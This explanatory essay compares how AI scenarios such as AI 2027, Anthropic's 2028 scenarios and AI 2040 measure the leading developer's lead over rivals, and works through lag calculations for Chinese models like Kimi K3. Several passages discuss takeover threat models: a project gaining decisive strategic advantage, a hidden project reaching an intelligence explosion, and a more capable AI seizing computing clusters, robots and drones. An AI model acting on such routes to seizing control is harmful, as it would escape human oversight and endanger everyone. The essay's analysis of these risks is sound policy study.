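# How AI scenarios measure the leading developer's lead

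## What is a leader's lead, and why do scenarios have to state it?

An AI scenario is a dated account of how advanced AI might develop over the coming years, covering which systems companies build, when they build them, and how rivals and governments react. In most scenarios one company or country is ahead, and its advantage over the others is its lead. If the writer doesn't say how large the lead is, much of the plot is vague too, because a leader that is two years ahead has choices it wouldn't have with a lead of two weeks.

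### Frontier models, compute and benchmarks

The companies in these scenarios build frontier models, which are, loosely, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews competing definitions of the term and concludes that there is still no agreed one. Some definitions are based on capability. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier models by what they can do and sets no fixed size, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

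Governments want a threshold that is easier to check, and some use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adopts that threshold as one of two tests for calling a model "frontier".

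Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, show that such a line can place a more capable model below a less capable one. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the line. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, falls below it because it took about 4 × 10²⁴, a fifth as much. Yet R1 scores 139 against GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score per model. The definition by capability is therefore the useful one for comparing rivals. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The leader is the developer (or country) at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it.

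Evaluators estimate capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, PortBench, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. A single benchmark covers few skills, so evaluators pool several. CAISI (2026) does this with a method called item response theory, which it explains by comparison with a school exam. From a table of which students got which questions right, a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here, AI models take the place of the students.

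Evaluators who use different tests can disagree about who is ahead. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that US and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. According to Epoch AI, whose data run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford measures the gap in scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch's index uses benchmark results. Both findings can be true, since a model can please voters and still fail hard questions.

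### Three comparisons

Writers on AI use "lead" for three comparisons: one laboratory against another, the United States against China, and closed models against open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers use it over the internet.

Epoch's scores from late 2025 show that a gap between laboratories can be very different from a gap between countries. Google released Gemini 3 Pro (ECI 154) in November, and OpenAI followed about three weeks later with GPT-5.2 (152). Alibaba, in China, had reached 145 with Qwen3-Max in September, though the margin of error on that score runs from 140 to 153. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If a scenario gives only a seven-month American lead over China, readers can't tell whether the leading American company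 could pause for even a week without a domestic rival overtaking it.

The gap between closed and open-weight models depends partly on which models companies choose to release as open weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b (ECI 140), and two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scored ten points higher (ECI 150).

Epoch AI finds that the gap between the United States and China closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the frontier American ones are closed. For the period Epoch covers, either gap could therefore serve as a rough estimate of the other. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a pair of scenarios from the American developer of the Claude models, reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves.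 If they do, open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier even if Chinese laboratories do not.

### Four ways to state a lead

Whichever rivals a writer compares, there are four common ways to put a size on the lead:

- **Months:** how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now.
- **Compute ratio:** how many times more computing power the leader has for training models, running them or doing research on them.
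- **Score gap:** how far apart the leader's and the follower's best models are on the same test or index at the same date.
- **Deployment gap:** how far what a developer has built is ahead of what others can use, or how much more widely one rival puts AI to work than another.

Anthropic's scenarios use several of these measures of the lead. The company competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has a stake in the figures it presents. On compute, it cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces only 4% as much total processing performance in 2026 as the American company NVIDIA, a ratio of 25 to 1 in NVIDIA's favor. On time, it puts American models only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes this fairly short lead to Chinese laboratories smuggling in chips, renting them abroad and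 copying from American models. Whether or not that explanation is right, the ratio of chip output alone isn't enough to work out the lead in months.

The country with the weaker models can even be ahead in deployment. In the less favourable of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China still shifts the balance of power in its favour because its economy and armed forces adopt AI faster.

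### What hangs on the size

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom imagines a leading developer whose AI is fully functional but whose safety controls need another six months of design and testing. If the developer pauses to finish them while rivals are close behind, it may lose its lead to a less careful team. The more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the controls. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also put this worry into a formal race model.

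Bostrom then considers a case in which a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader using the safe AI has to compete with a slower system for as long as the handicap lasts, so it needs a large margin in technology or computing power. A scenario writer who wants the leader to pause therefore has to give it a lead in time, while one who wants it to run a slower but safer system has to say how much spare computing power it has.

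Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models faster and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The lead also limits what rivals can do in response. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American laboratories make large advances in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Computer security offers the clearest example of how such a head start can help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Attackers who later get an equally good model can't use those bugs, as they could have if they had got it first.

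A lead can also become permanent. RAND, the American policy research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a head start in artificial general intelligence that turns into lasting dominance because better AI, wider deployment and reinvested profits reinforce one another and keep widening the gap. People who agree on the size of a lead can therefore disagree on whether to welcome it, since the same slack lets a leader be careful and dictate terms. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months, and trusts democracies to use it well. Bostrom is less sure, because closer competition makes it harder to work safely but also makes it less likely that a small group takes control of the future. How much weight to give that second risk depends on one's values and on who the small group would be.

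### Bostrom's front-runner

Bostrom had raised the question of the front-runner's lead three years earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the fifth chapter, he asks whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological and other advantage large enough to dominate the world completely. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) reduces the answer to the gap in capability between the project and everyone else: the project gets the advantage if the gap is large enough, and a faster takeoff widens it. Takeoff is the transition from AI at the human level to AI far above it.

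The argument compares two lengths of time, the lead and the takeoff. To gauge typical leads, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the Cold War superpowers competed. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States. The gap between the first country and the second was about 4 months for satellites, about one month for human spaceflight, and about 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Leads of a few months to a few years therefore look normal. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a normal lead will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, the same lead hardly matters, and several projects go through the takeoff at the same time.

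In the intermediate case, the takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months before the follower, so the two takeoffs overlap. The AI takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point from which it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it. It then takes only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the three months in between to disable its competitors for good.

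The lead in this example is six months at both the start and the end, but developers make much more progress in six months by the end. The gap in capability therefore grows much wider, even though the lead in calendar time stays the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has written several AI scenarios, turned this into a rule of thumb in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He conjectures that when technological progress speeds up, the lead a project needs to dominate shrinks in proportion. If a three-year lead would have been enough at the old pace, a lead of under four months would be enough at ten times that pace. He considers leads of 0.3 to 3 years reasonably common in technology today, so in his view even a gradual takeoff could end with one actor in control if the leader keeps its lead for a few years.

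The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, doubts that AI will behave this way, because new technologies normally spread. A small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually earns more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he calls conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project could defeat the rest of the world militarily without outproducing it. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

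His arithmetic depends on where the leader starts. By the same reasoning, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold gain, and a country the size of the United States would need far less. The objection is therefore strong against a scenario in which a lone company outpaces the whole world, but much weaker against one in which a large country outpaces one other country.

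Bostrom also expected the lead to depend on what followers do. They can limit it by copying the leader, but a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to use them.

All of this assumes that someone can measure the lead. In spring 2026, published estimates of the American lead over China included 2.7 percent from Stanford HAI and about eight months from CAISI, while the test results DeepSeek published for its own model implied about two months. Epoch AI's series, which ended in December 2025, had averaged seven months and never fallen below four. It is unclear how far these figures conflict, because comparing a percentage with a number of months requires knowing how fast the frontier moves on the scale behind the percentage.

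## How do published scenarios state the lead?

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow one company's lead from late 2025 to October 2027, where their story splits into two endings. They invented the company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. It competes with other American developers and with DeepCent, which stands for China's leading laboratory. The story gives these lags along the way:

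| Date in the story | Who is behind OpenBrain, and by how much | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other companies, 3 to 9 months | Rivals pour money into giant data centres of their own |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent, about 6 months | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and begins to pool its laboratories |
| February 2027 | DeepCent gets a copy of OpenBrain's newest model | Chinese spies steal the model, Agent-2 |
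| July 2027 | Other American companies, about 6 months | Their new releases approach what OpenBrain had in January |
| August 2027 | DeepCent, 2 months | DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace |
| September 2027 | DeepCent, 2 months | OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve its newest model, Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | DeepCent, 2 months | A committee of company and government members debates whether to stop using Agent-4 |

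Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce the first figure, 3 to 9 months, with the words "We imagine", and the main text gives no calculation for it. They attribute DeepCent's six-month lag to American export controls, which limit the chips China can buy and leave it with smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the best. They don't work out why a shortage of that size would put DeepCent six months behind rather than three or twelve. Six months is still a sensible assumption, because Chinese models trailed by seven months on average in Epoch AI's data.

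The two-month figure is harder to reconcile with past data, since Epoch's series never fell below four months. In the story, DeepCent gets this close by stealing Agent-2 and then learning from a spy how OpenBrain designs its next models. In August the spy is caught and Washington tightens the chip restrictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expect the gap to lengthen, but DeepCent is still two months behind in September and October.

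DeepCent can stay about two months behind OpenBrain while working at half OpenBrain's current pace, because the two months measure how long ago OpenBrain stood where DeepCent stands now. In August, DeepCent's AI makes its research ten times faster than it would be without AI help. OpenBrain had the same speed-up in June and has since reached 25 times. DeepCent can therefore cover in about two months what OpenBrain did in the previous two, so the lag in months stays the same while the gap in capability widens.

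In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's closest rival by the summer of 2027 is the Chinese company DeepCent, which is two months behind. The other American companies are about six months behind, at least judging by what they release. When people at OpenBrain argue against a pause that autumn, they cite DeepCent's two-month gap. A reader who remembered only the scenario's opening figure of 3 to 9 months would overestimate how long OpenBrain could pause without losing its lead.

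The unit also changes with the question. OpenBrain's leaders count months when they consider whether their lead is long enough to allow a pause, while the White House counts computing power when it considers how to protect America's lead. Its contingency plan is to seize the data centres of the trailing American companies and hand them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. Nobody in the story works out how many months the extra computing power would add to the lead.

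For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They are much less certain about 2027, when they think AI could plausibly improve up to about five times faster or slower than they describe. They still give DeepCent's lag as a single number, although it depends on the scenario's pace of AI progress as much as the dates do.

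### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the two scenarios it published in May 2026, Anthropic states the lead by country, comparing American models as a group with Chinese ones. It gives no figure for the leading American company's margin over its domestic rivals. In the first scenario, the United States tightens its export controls and disrupts the copying of American models. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

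CAISI put the American lead in spring 2026 at about eight months. The second scenario's lead of a few months in 2028 would be similar or somewhat smaller. For the first scenario, the lead would have to grow to between one and a half and three times CAISI's figure within about two years.

Anthropic explains how a lead in computing power would become a lead in algorithms and then in models. In its account, a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to make its algorithms efficient. As models take over more of the research, the better model also helps to build its successor.

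It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, and a forecast that Huawei's output will halve relative to NVIDIA's between 2026 and 2027. But it never explains how to get from an 11-to-1 ratio in computing power to a lead of 12 to 24 months. It first presents those 12 to 24 months as a lead that America and its allies may be able to "lock in" if they act now, so the figure is a policy target as well as a description of 2028.

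Some evidence suggests that chips matter this much. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories name a shortage of computing power as a chief constraint on better models and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". These statements make it more likely that tighter controls would lengthen the lead, but they are no reason to expect 12 months rather than nine.

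Anthropic's interest in the controls matters because it can easily fit either outcome to its argument, attributing a short lead to loopholes and a growing lead to the controls. Closing one loophole would be a fairer test. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they can do because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published in May. If such a law took effect and Chinese models still kept pace, Anthropic's explanation of the short lead would look much weaker.

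Anthropic also changes units. It describes four fronts of competition: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition. It calls capability the most important, but China's advantage in the second scenario comes from faster adoption and from distribution, as Chinese firms sell cheap, adequate models worldwide from data centres that run on older chips. The change from "12 to 24 months" to "a few months" is therefore only part of the difference between the two scenarios.

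### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the leader gives up its lead on purpose. It is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which is a forecast. Without a deal, the companies in the scenario would build superintelligence in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. They then move the chips to licensed sites that each side's auditors can inspect. Existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the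 countries pause the increases at roughly the level of the best human experts.

In Alexander's account, China has reason to sign because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. The American government signs because it sees the race getting out of control and believes it can't slow down alone without giving China an advantage.

Followers catch up under the deal because slower progress gives them more time and the leading companies have to publish their methods. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would open almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs to the public at once. The trained models and much of the training data would stay locked in the data centres, but anyone could buy computing power there and work with the same access as a leading company's researchers.

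The supplement roughly estimates that about 67% of the leader's algorithmic progress would leak out under full publication. Some would stay inside because it consists of improvements to large datasets, not ideas that people can read and reuse. The estimate is 47% if the data centres release only vetted reports but researchers can still go home, and 14% if researchers have to stay inside and can't communicate with anyone. The team stresses that it has no security experts and would welcome better forecasts.

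One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that publishing would stop companies from racing for better algorithms, because whoever finds a method first still has an advantage. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had largely accepted this point and now thought that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulation.

Once the open competitors are meant to be level, the lead that matters is their lead over a secret project that breaks the deal. The team estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander then assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that this project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a rapidly growing pace. In the plan, that period is the deadline for the two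 countries to get what they want from the deal.

Critics and defenders of Plan A disagree about whether the open projects should keep advancing in the meantime. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a defender argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else was also advancing, but under a total ban on AI development it could keep improving its algorithms for a decade and come out ahead. A critic replied that a cheat would find it easier to win under Plan A, because a slightly smarter AI could take over a few percent of the vast computing clusters, along with existing robots and drones. Without these, the critic argued, the cheat would have a clever system but little to run it on. They disagree partly about how much a lead in capability is worth when the rest of the world has plenty of machinery to capture.

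The plan limits gaps in wealth as well as in AI. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would then grow by a factor of 1.25 each year, or about ninefold in ten years. Two countries with equally good models could still end up very unequal if one put them to use faster. In the scenario, the governments restrict this kind of growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

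Kokotajlo wants the deal to be reversible. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he proposes that if the deal breaks down, each side should be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. That would roughly restore the old balance of computing power, but it couldn't restore the leader's knowledge advantage, because by then its rivals would have read its research for years.

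In the same interview, he says he expects that slowing the Americans would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If he is right, then in any scenario with a pause, a leader that stops for six months would lose less than six months of its lead. How much less would depend on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, so they hope for its level field but don't expect it.

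### Scenarios that don't count in months

Some writers care less about the exact distance between rivals than about how many rivals there are. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is written for policymakers who want to test a policy against several futures. CFG built its five scenarios by consulting experts and combining different assumptions about how fast AI progresses and how concentrated power over it becomes. The scenarios include a plateau in capability, a few companies gathering power, competition between states, and a rapid takeoff by self-improving systems.

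In a design like this, the lead is a setting that the writer varies. That suits its purpose, since a policy that works only if one company dominates is risky. But concentration and lead are different quantities. A dominant company may be a month or five years ahead of the next one, and how long it can pause depends on that gap. CFG also expects that AI agents doing research could compress years of advances into months, in which case a rival only a few months behind could be far less capable.

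*Europe 2031* compares regions by their share of the world's computing power. Shares are easy to understand and to convert into a ratio, but a region's share can fall even while it is building quickly. In *AI 2027*, China's share falls from 12% to 10% in the year it builds an enormous data centre, because others are building too.

A regional share can also credit computing power to the wrong side. The Southeast Asian data centres that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly use would count towards Southeast Asia's share, although they help Chinese developers. Similarly, Europe's share could count either the machines in Europe or those European developers control. Either figure may be useful, but a European data centre that runs American models does little to help European developers catch up with American ones.

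In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the ease of catching up as a separate axis from who is ahead. This is a useful addition to any lead stated in months, because a six-month lead may be gone in six months or less if followers can copy a breakthrough quickly, but may last for years if they can't.

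The other scenarios also differ in how easy it is to catch up with the leader. Anthropic's two futures differ mainly in how easy Washington makes it for China to catch up. Plan A makes catching up easy by design. In *AI 2027*, catching up is easy for DeepCent as long as it has spies inside OpenBrain. It becomes harder in August 2027, when DeepCent loses its last spies and has to train its own models from then on. The lag is two months both before and after this change, so readers couldn't detect the change from the lag alone.

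### The six scenarios compared

In these scenarios, a lead in computing power doesn't convert simply into a lead in months. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10%, a ratio of 7 to 1, and the American lead is two months. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the ratio is about one and a half times as large, at about 11 to 1, but the lead is at least six times as long, at 12 to 24 months.

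OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 is shorter than the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's scenario partly because DeepCent has stolen a model, while in Anthropic's scenario the United States has largely blocked such shortcuts. The leads are much closer when measured by the amount of progress they contain. By June 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's overall progress about five times faster, so its two-month lead in August contains at least ten months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research but doesn't say by how much, so its 12 to 24 months can't be converted in the same way.

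| Scenario | Who leads whom | Unit | Size of the lead | What changes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain over American rivals and DeepCent | Months, with shares of computing power alongside | 3 to 9 months over other companies at first; over DeepCent 6 months, then 2 | Theft, China's chip shortage, AI-assisted research | Mostly assumed; the chip shortage explains DeepCent's lag but not its exact length |
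| Anthropic | United States over China | Months, compute ratio, adoption | 12 to 24 months and growing, or a few months | Export controls, copying of American models, speed of adoption | Argues for the cause but doesn't derive the months; campaigns for the controls |
| AI Futures Project | United States over China, and leading companies over the rest | Shared ceiling on capability; years a hidden project would need | Roughly level in the open; more than ten years over a hidden project | Published research, slower progress, audits | A recommendation, with rough estimates behind it |
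| CFG | Dominant developers over others | Concentration of power | Differs between the five scenarios | Speed of progress and spread of power | Assumptions chosen to give policymakers a range of futures |
| *Europe 2031* | One region over another | Share of computing power | Depends on the regions compared | Building faster or slower than other regions | A share alone gives no lead in time |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Leader over followers | Ease of catching up | Easy or hard, with no set distance | How readily followers can copy breakthroughs | An open question that defines different futures |

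## What does a lead of some months measure?

Most of these scenarios give the lead in months, which can mean either how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, one analyst estimated about five months by the first measure and about eleven by the second.

### The two lags

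On a graph with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, the leader and the follower each have a rising line, with the leader's above the follower's. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the two lines at today's date. The backward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's point at today's date back to the leader's line. The forward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from the leader's point at today's date forward to the follower's line.

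In symbols, let L(t) be the leader's capability on date t, F(t) the follower's, and T today's date. Then:

- Backward-looking lag = T − s, where s is the date on which L(s) = F(T).
- Forward-looking lag = u − T, where u is the date on which F(u) = L(T).

Anyone with good enough records can look up the date s, because it is in the past, but the date u is in the future and has to be forecast.

The two lags are equal only under one condition. For any level of capability, call the time between the leader reaching it and the follower reaching it the follower's delay at that level. The leader reached the follower's present level on date s and the follower reached it today, so T − s is the delay at the follower's present level. The leader reached its own present level today and the follower will reach it on date u, so u − T is the delay at today's frontier. The lags are therefore equal exactly when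 the two delays are equal, which means that the follower will need as long to reach today's frontier as it needed to reach the level it has now, counting each time from the leader's arrival. (The proof assumes that both lines keep rising, so that each passes a given level only once.)

If both developers improve at constant rates, the backward-looking lag is the capability gap divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's rate. Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead on some scale and gains 14 points a year. The backward-looking lag is then six months. The forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, is also six months if the follower gains 14 points a year, but it is more than eight months if the follower gains 10 and four months if it gains 21.

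When progress is speeding up, a follower can be slower than the leader on any given day and still reach the leader's current position in the same time the leader took to get there from the follower's position. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027 and works at half its pace. If DeepCent speeds up just as OpenBrain did two months before, it will reach OpenBrain's August position in two months. If it stays at half of OpenBrain's August pace, it could need up to four months to cover what OpenBrain did in the last two.

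### Measuring a lag between releases

Nobody can observe these smooth lines, because companies release models weeks or months apart, and a follower's new model almost never scores exactly the same as one of the leader's earlier models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes three ways of dealing with this.

An analyst can measure the lag from the release of the leader's last frontier model that scored below the follower. This overstates the lag, because the leader had not yet shown the follower's level of capability on that date. Measuring from the leader's first model that scored above the follower understates the lag, because the leader passed the follower's level some time before that release. It also ignores how far above the follower that model scored.

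The remaining option is to fit a trend line to each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it doesn't favour either side and also shows whether the lag is growing. But the result depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses. And if a follower makes a real breakthrough, a line through two years of its models will barely move until several more models show the same improvement.

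The same test results can also give different lags, depending on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the closed frontier for each day from January to late May 2026. The lag averaged four months when counted from the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than the open one. The average rose to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. The same models were an average of 8 points apart on the ECI. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on that index, so 8 points equal almost seven months of progress.

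The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day between the follower's releases and then drops suddenly with the next one. On Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026, the best Chinese model on 15 July 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was between 7.1 and 7.9 months behind the American frontier. The next day Kimi K3 came out, and the lag fell to between 4.4 and 5.3 months. A lag measured on a release day is at a low point. Epoch's seven-month average for China since 2023 counts every day, including the long waits between models, so it is the better starting point for a scenario.

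Readers can also mistake one model's lag for a whole country's. CAISI's figure of about eight months for spring 2026 is based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose closest American match in its tests was GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch's index similarly places DeepSeek's model just below GPT-5. But four days before that model came out, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores almost two points higher on the index. By Epoch's scores, China's best model was five to six and a half months behind when it came out. The two Chinese models' margins of error overlap, so it isn't certain that Kimi K2.6 was better.

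### Kimi K3, worked through

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. Kimi K3 had just beaten the best American models in a public vote on front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see.

scaling01 calculated the lag on two indices. One comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The other is the ECI. The table sets the results beside a check that uses the score Epoch later gave Kimi K3.

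| How the lag is measured | Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 | ECI, scaling01 | ECI, with Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the last American frontier model below Kimi K3 | 1.6 months | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| From the first American frontier model above it | 1.2 months | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| By trend line | 2.9 months | 6.1 months | 5.1 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, the figures of 1.6 and 1.2 months are the gaps between the release of Kimi K3 and the releases of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 (49 days earlier) and Claude Fable 5 (37 days earlier). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the Chinese model's score of 57 as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Measuring from GPT-5.5 instead would give 2.8 months, nearly the same as the trend lines give.

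The ECI figures need more care, since scaling01 is a lone blogger who wrote within days of the release and had to estimate Kimi K3's score from the few results available. The estimate was 155.5, and Epoch's own score in its September data is 157.3. Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in, and American scores rose too. Claude Fable 5, for example, rose from 160 when scaling01 wrote to 162.5 in the September data. Kimi K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March (158.6), so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months holds. Comparing scaling01's estimate with the September scores would wrongly place Kimi K3 below GPT-5.3 Codex.

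The trend-line figures differ partly because they compare slightly different things. scaling01 measured from a Chinese trend line to an American one, while the check places Kimi K3's own score on Epoch's frontier trend line, which passed 157.3 around 10 February. Kimi K3 doesn't seem to have departed from the earlier trend in any case, since thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that its unofficial early ECI score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line.

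The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the four weeks between two OpenAI releases, not a margin of error. Epoch gives Kimi K3's score a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch's trend line, the frontier passed the lower score in early December 2025 and the higher one in mid-April 2026, so the uncertainty in this score alone allows a lag of about three to seven months. Even seven months is at the lower end of the 6 to 12 months that Axios described as the earlier estimates, while a three-month lag would still leave the lead far from erased.

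The lag also depends on the kind of work. In front-end code, Kimi K3 had no lag. In hard mathematics, scaling01 found it still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI had the model attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. If a scenario depends on cyberattacks, a lag averaged over all subjects could be the wrong one to use.

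scaling01 also asked when Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April. The Chinese trend line reaches that level on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. The 11 months can be compared with the 4.4 to 5.3 months, since each is a delay between one side reaching a level and the other side reaching it. The forward-looking lag, as defined above, is how much longer China would need, which is 7.7 months counted from Kimi K3's release in July 2026.

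The forecast is much weaker than the backward-looking figures. Epoch had published no ECI score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The forecast range ignores this uncertainty. Moonshot was gaining about 14 points a year, so if the true score were 166, Moonshot would need over four months longer to reach it. The forecast date also depends on the trend line. Moonshot's own line reaches 161 in late December 2026, ten weeks before the line for China as a whole. If the trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a later Epoch estimate of six to seven months between two newer models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the lag had not closed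 by then.

### Why scenarios use months, and what a month is worth

Months are a convenient unit for scenario writers. Most readers understand them, whereas a lead of 8 ECI points means nothing to most people. Writers can also put a lead in months on the scenario's timeline, next to the time it takes to pass a law or build a data centre. Most importantly, they can compare it with the length of a safety programme, such as the six months of extra design and testing in Bostrom's example.

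That comparison needs the forward-looking lag, because a leader that stops completely keeps its lead until the follower reaches the point where it stopped. The figures for July 2026 give different answers for Bostrom's six months. The backward-looking lag of about five months suggests that American developers couldn't all have paused for that long without China catching up. The forecast for China as a whole, 7.7 months, suggests that they could, with some weeks to spare. Moonshot's own trend line cuts the time to 5.3 months, which again suggests that they couldn't. All three figures assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace while the Americans paused, which Kokotajlo doubts.

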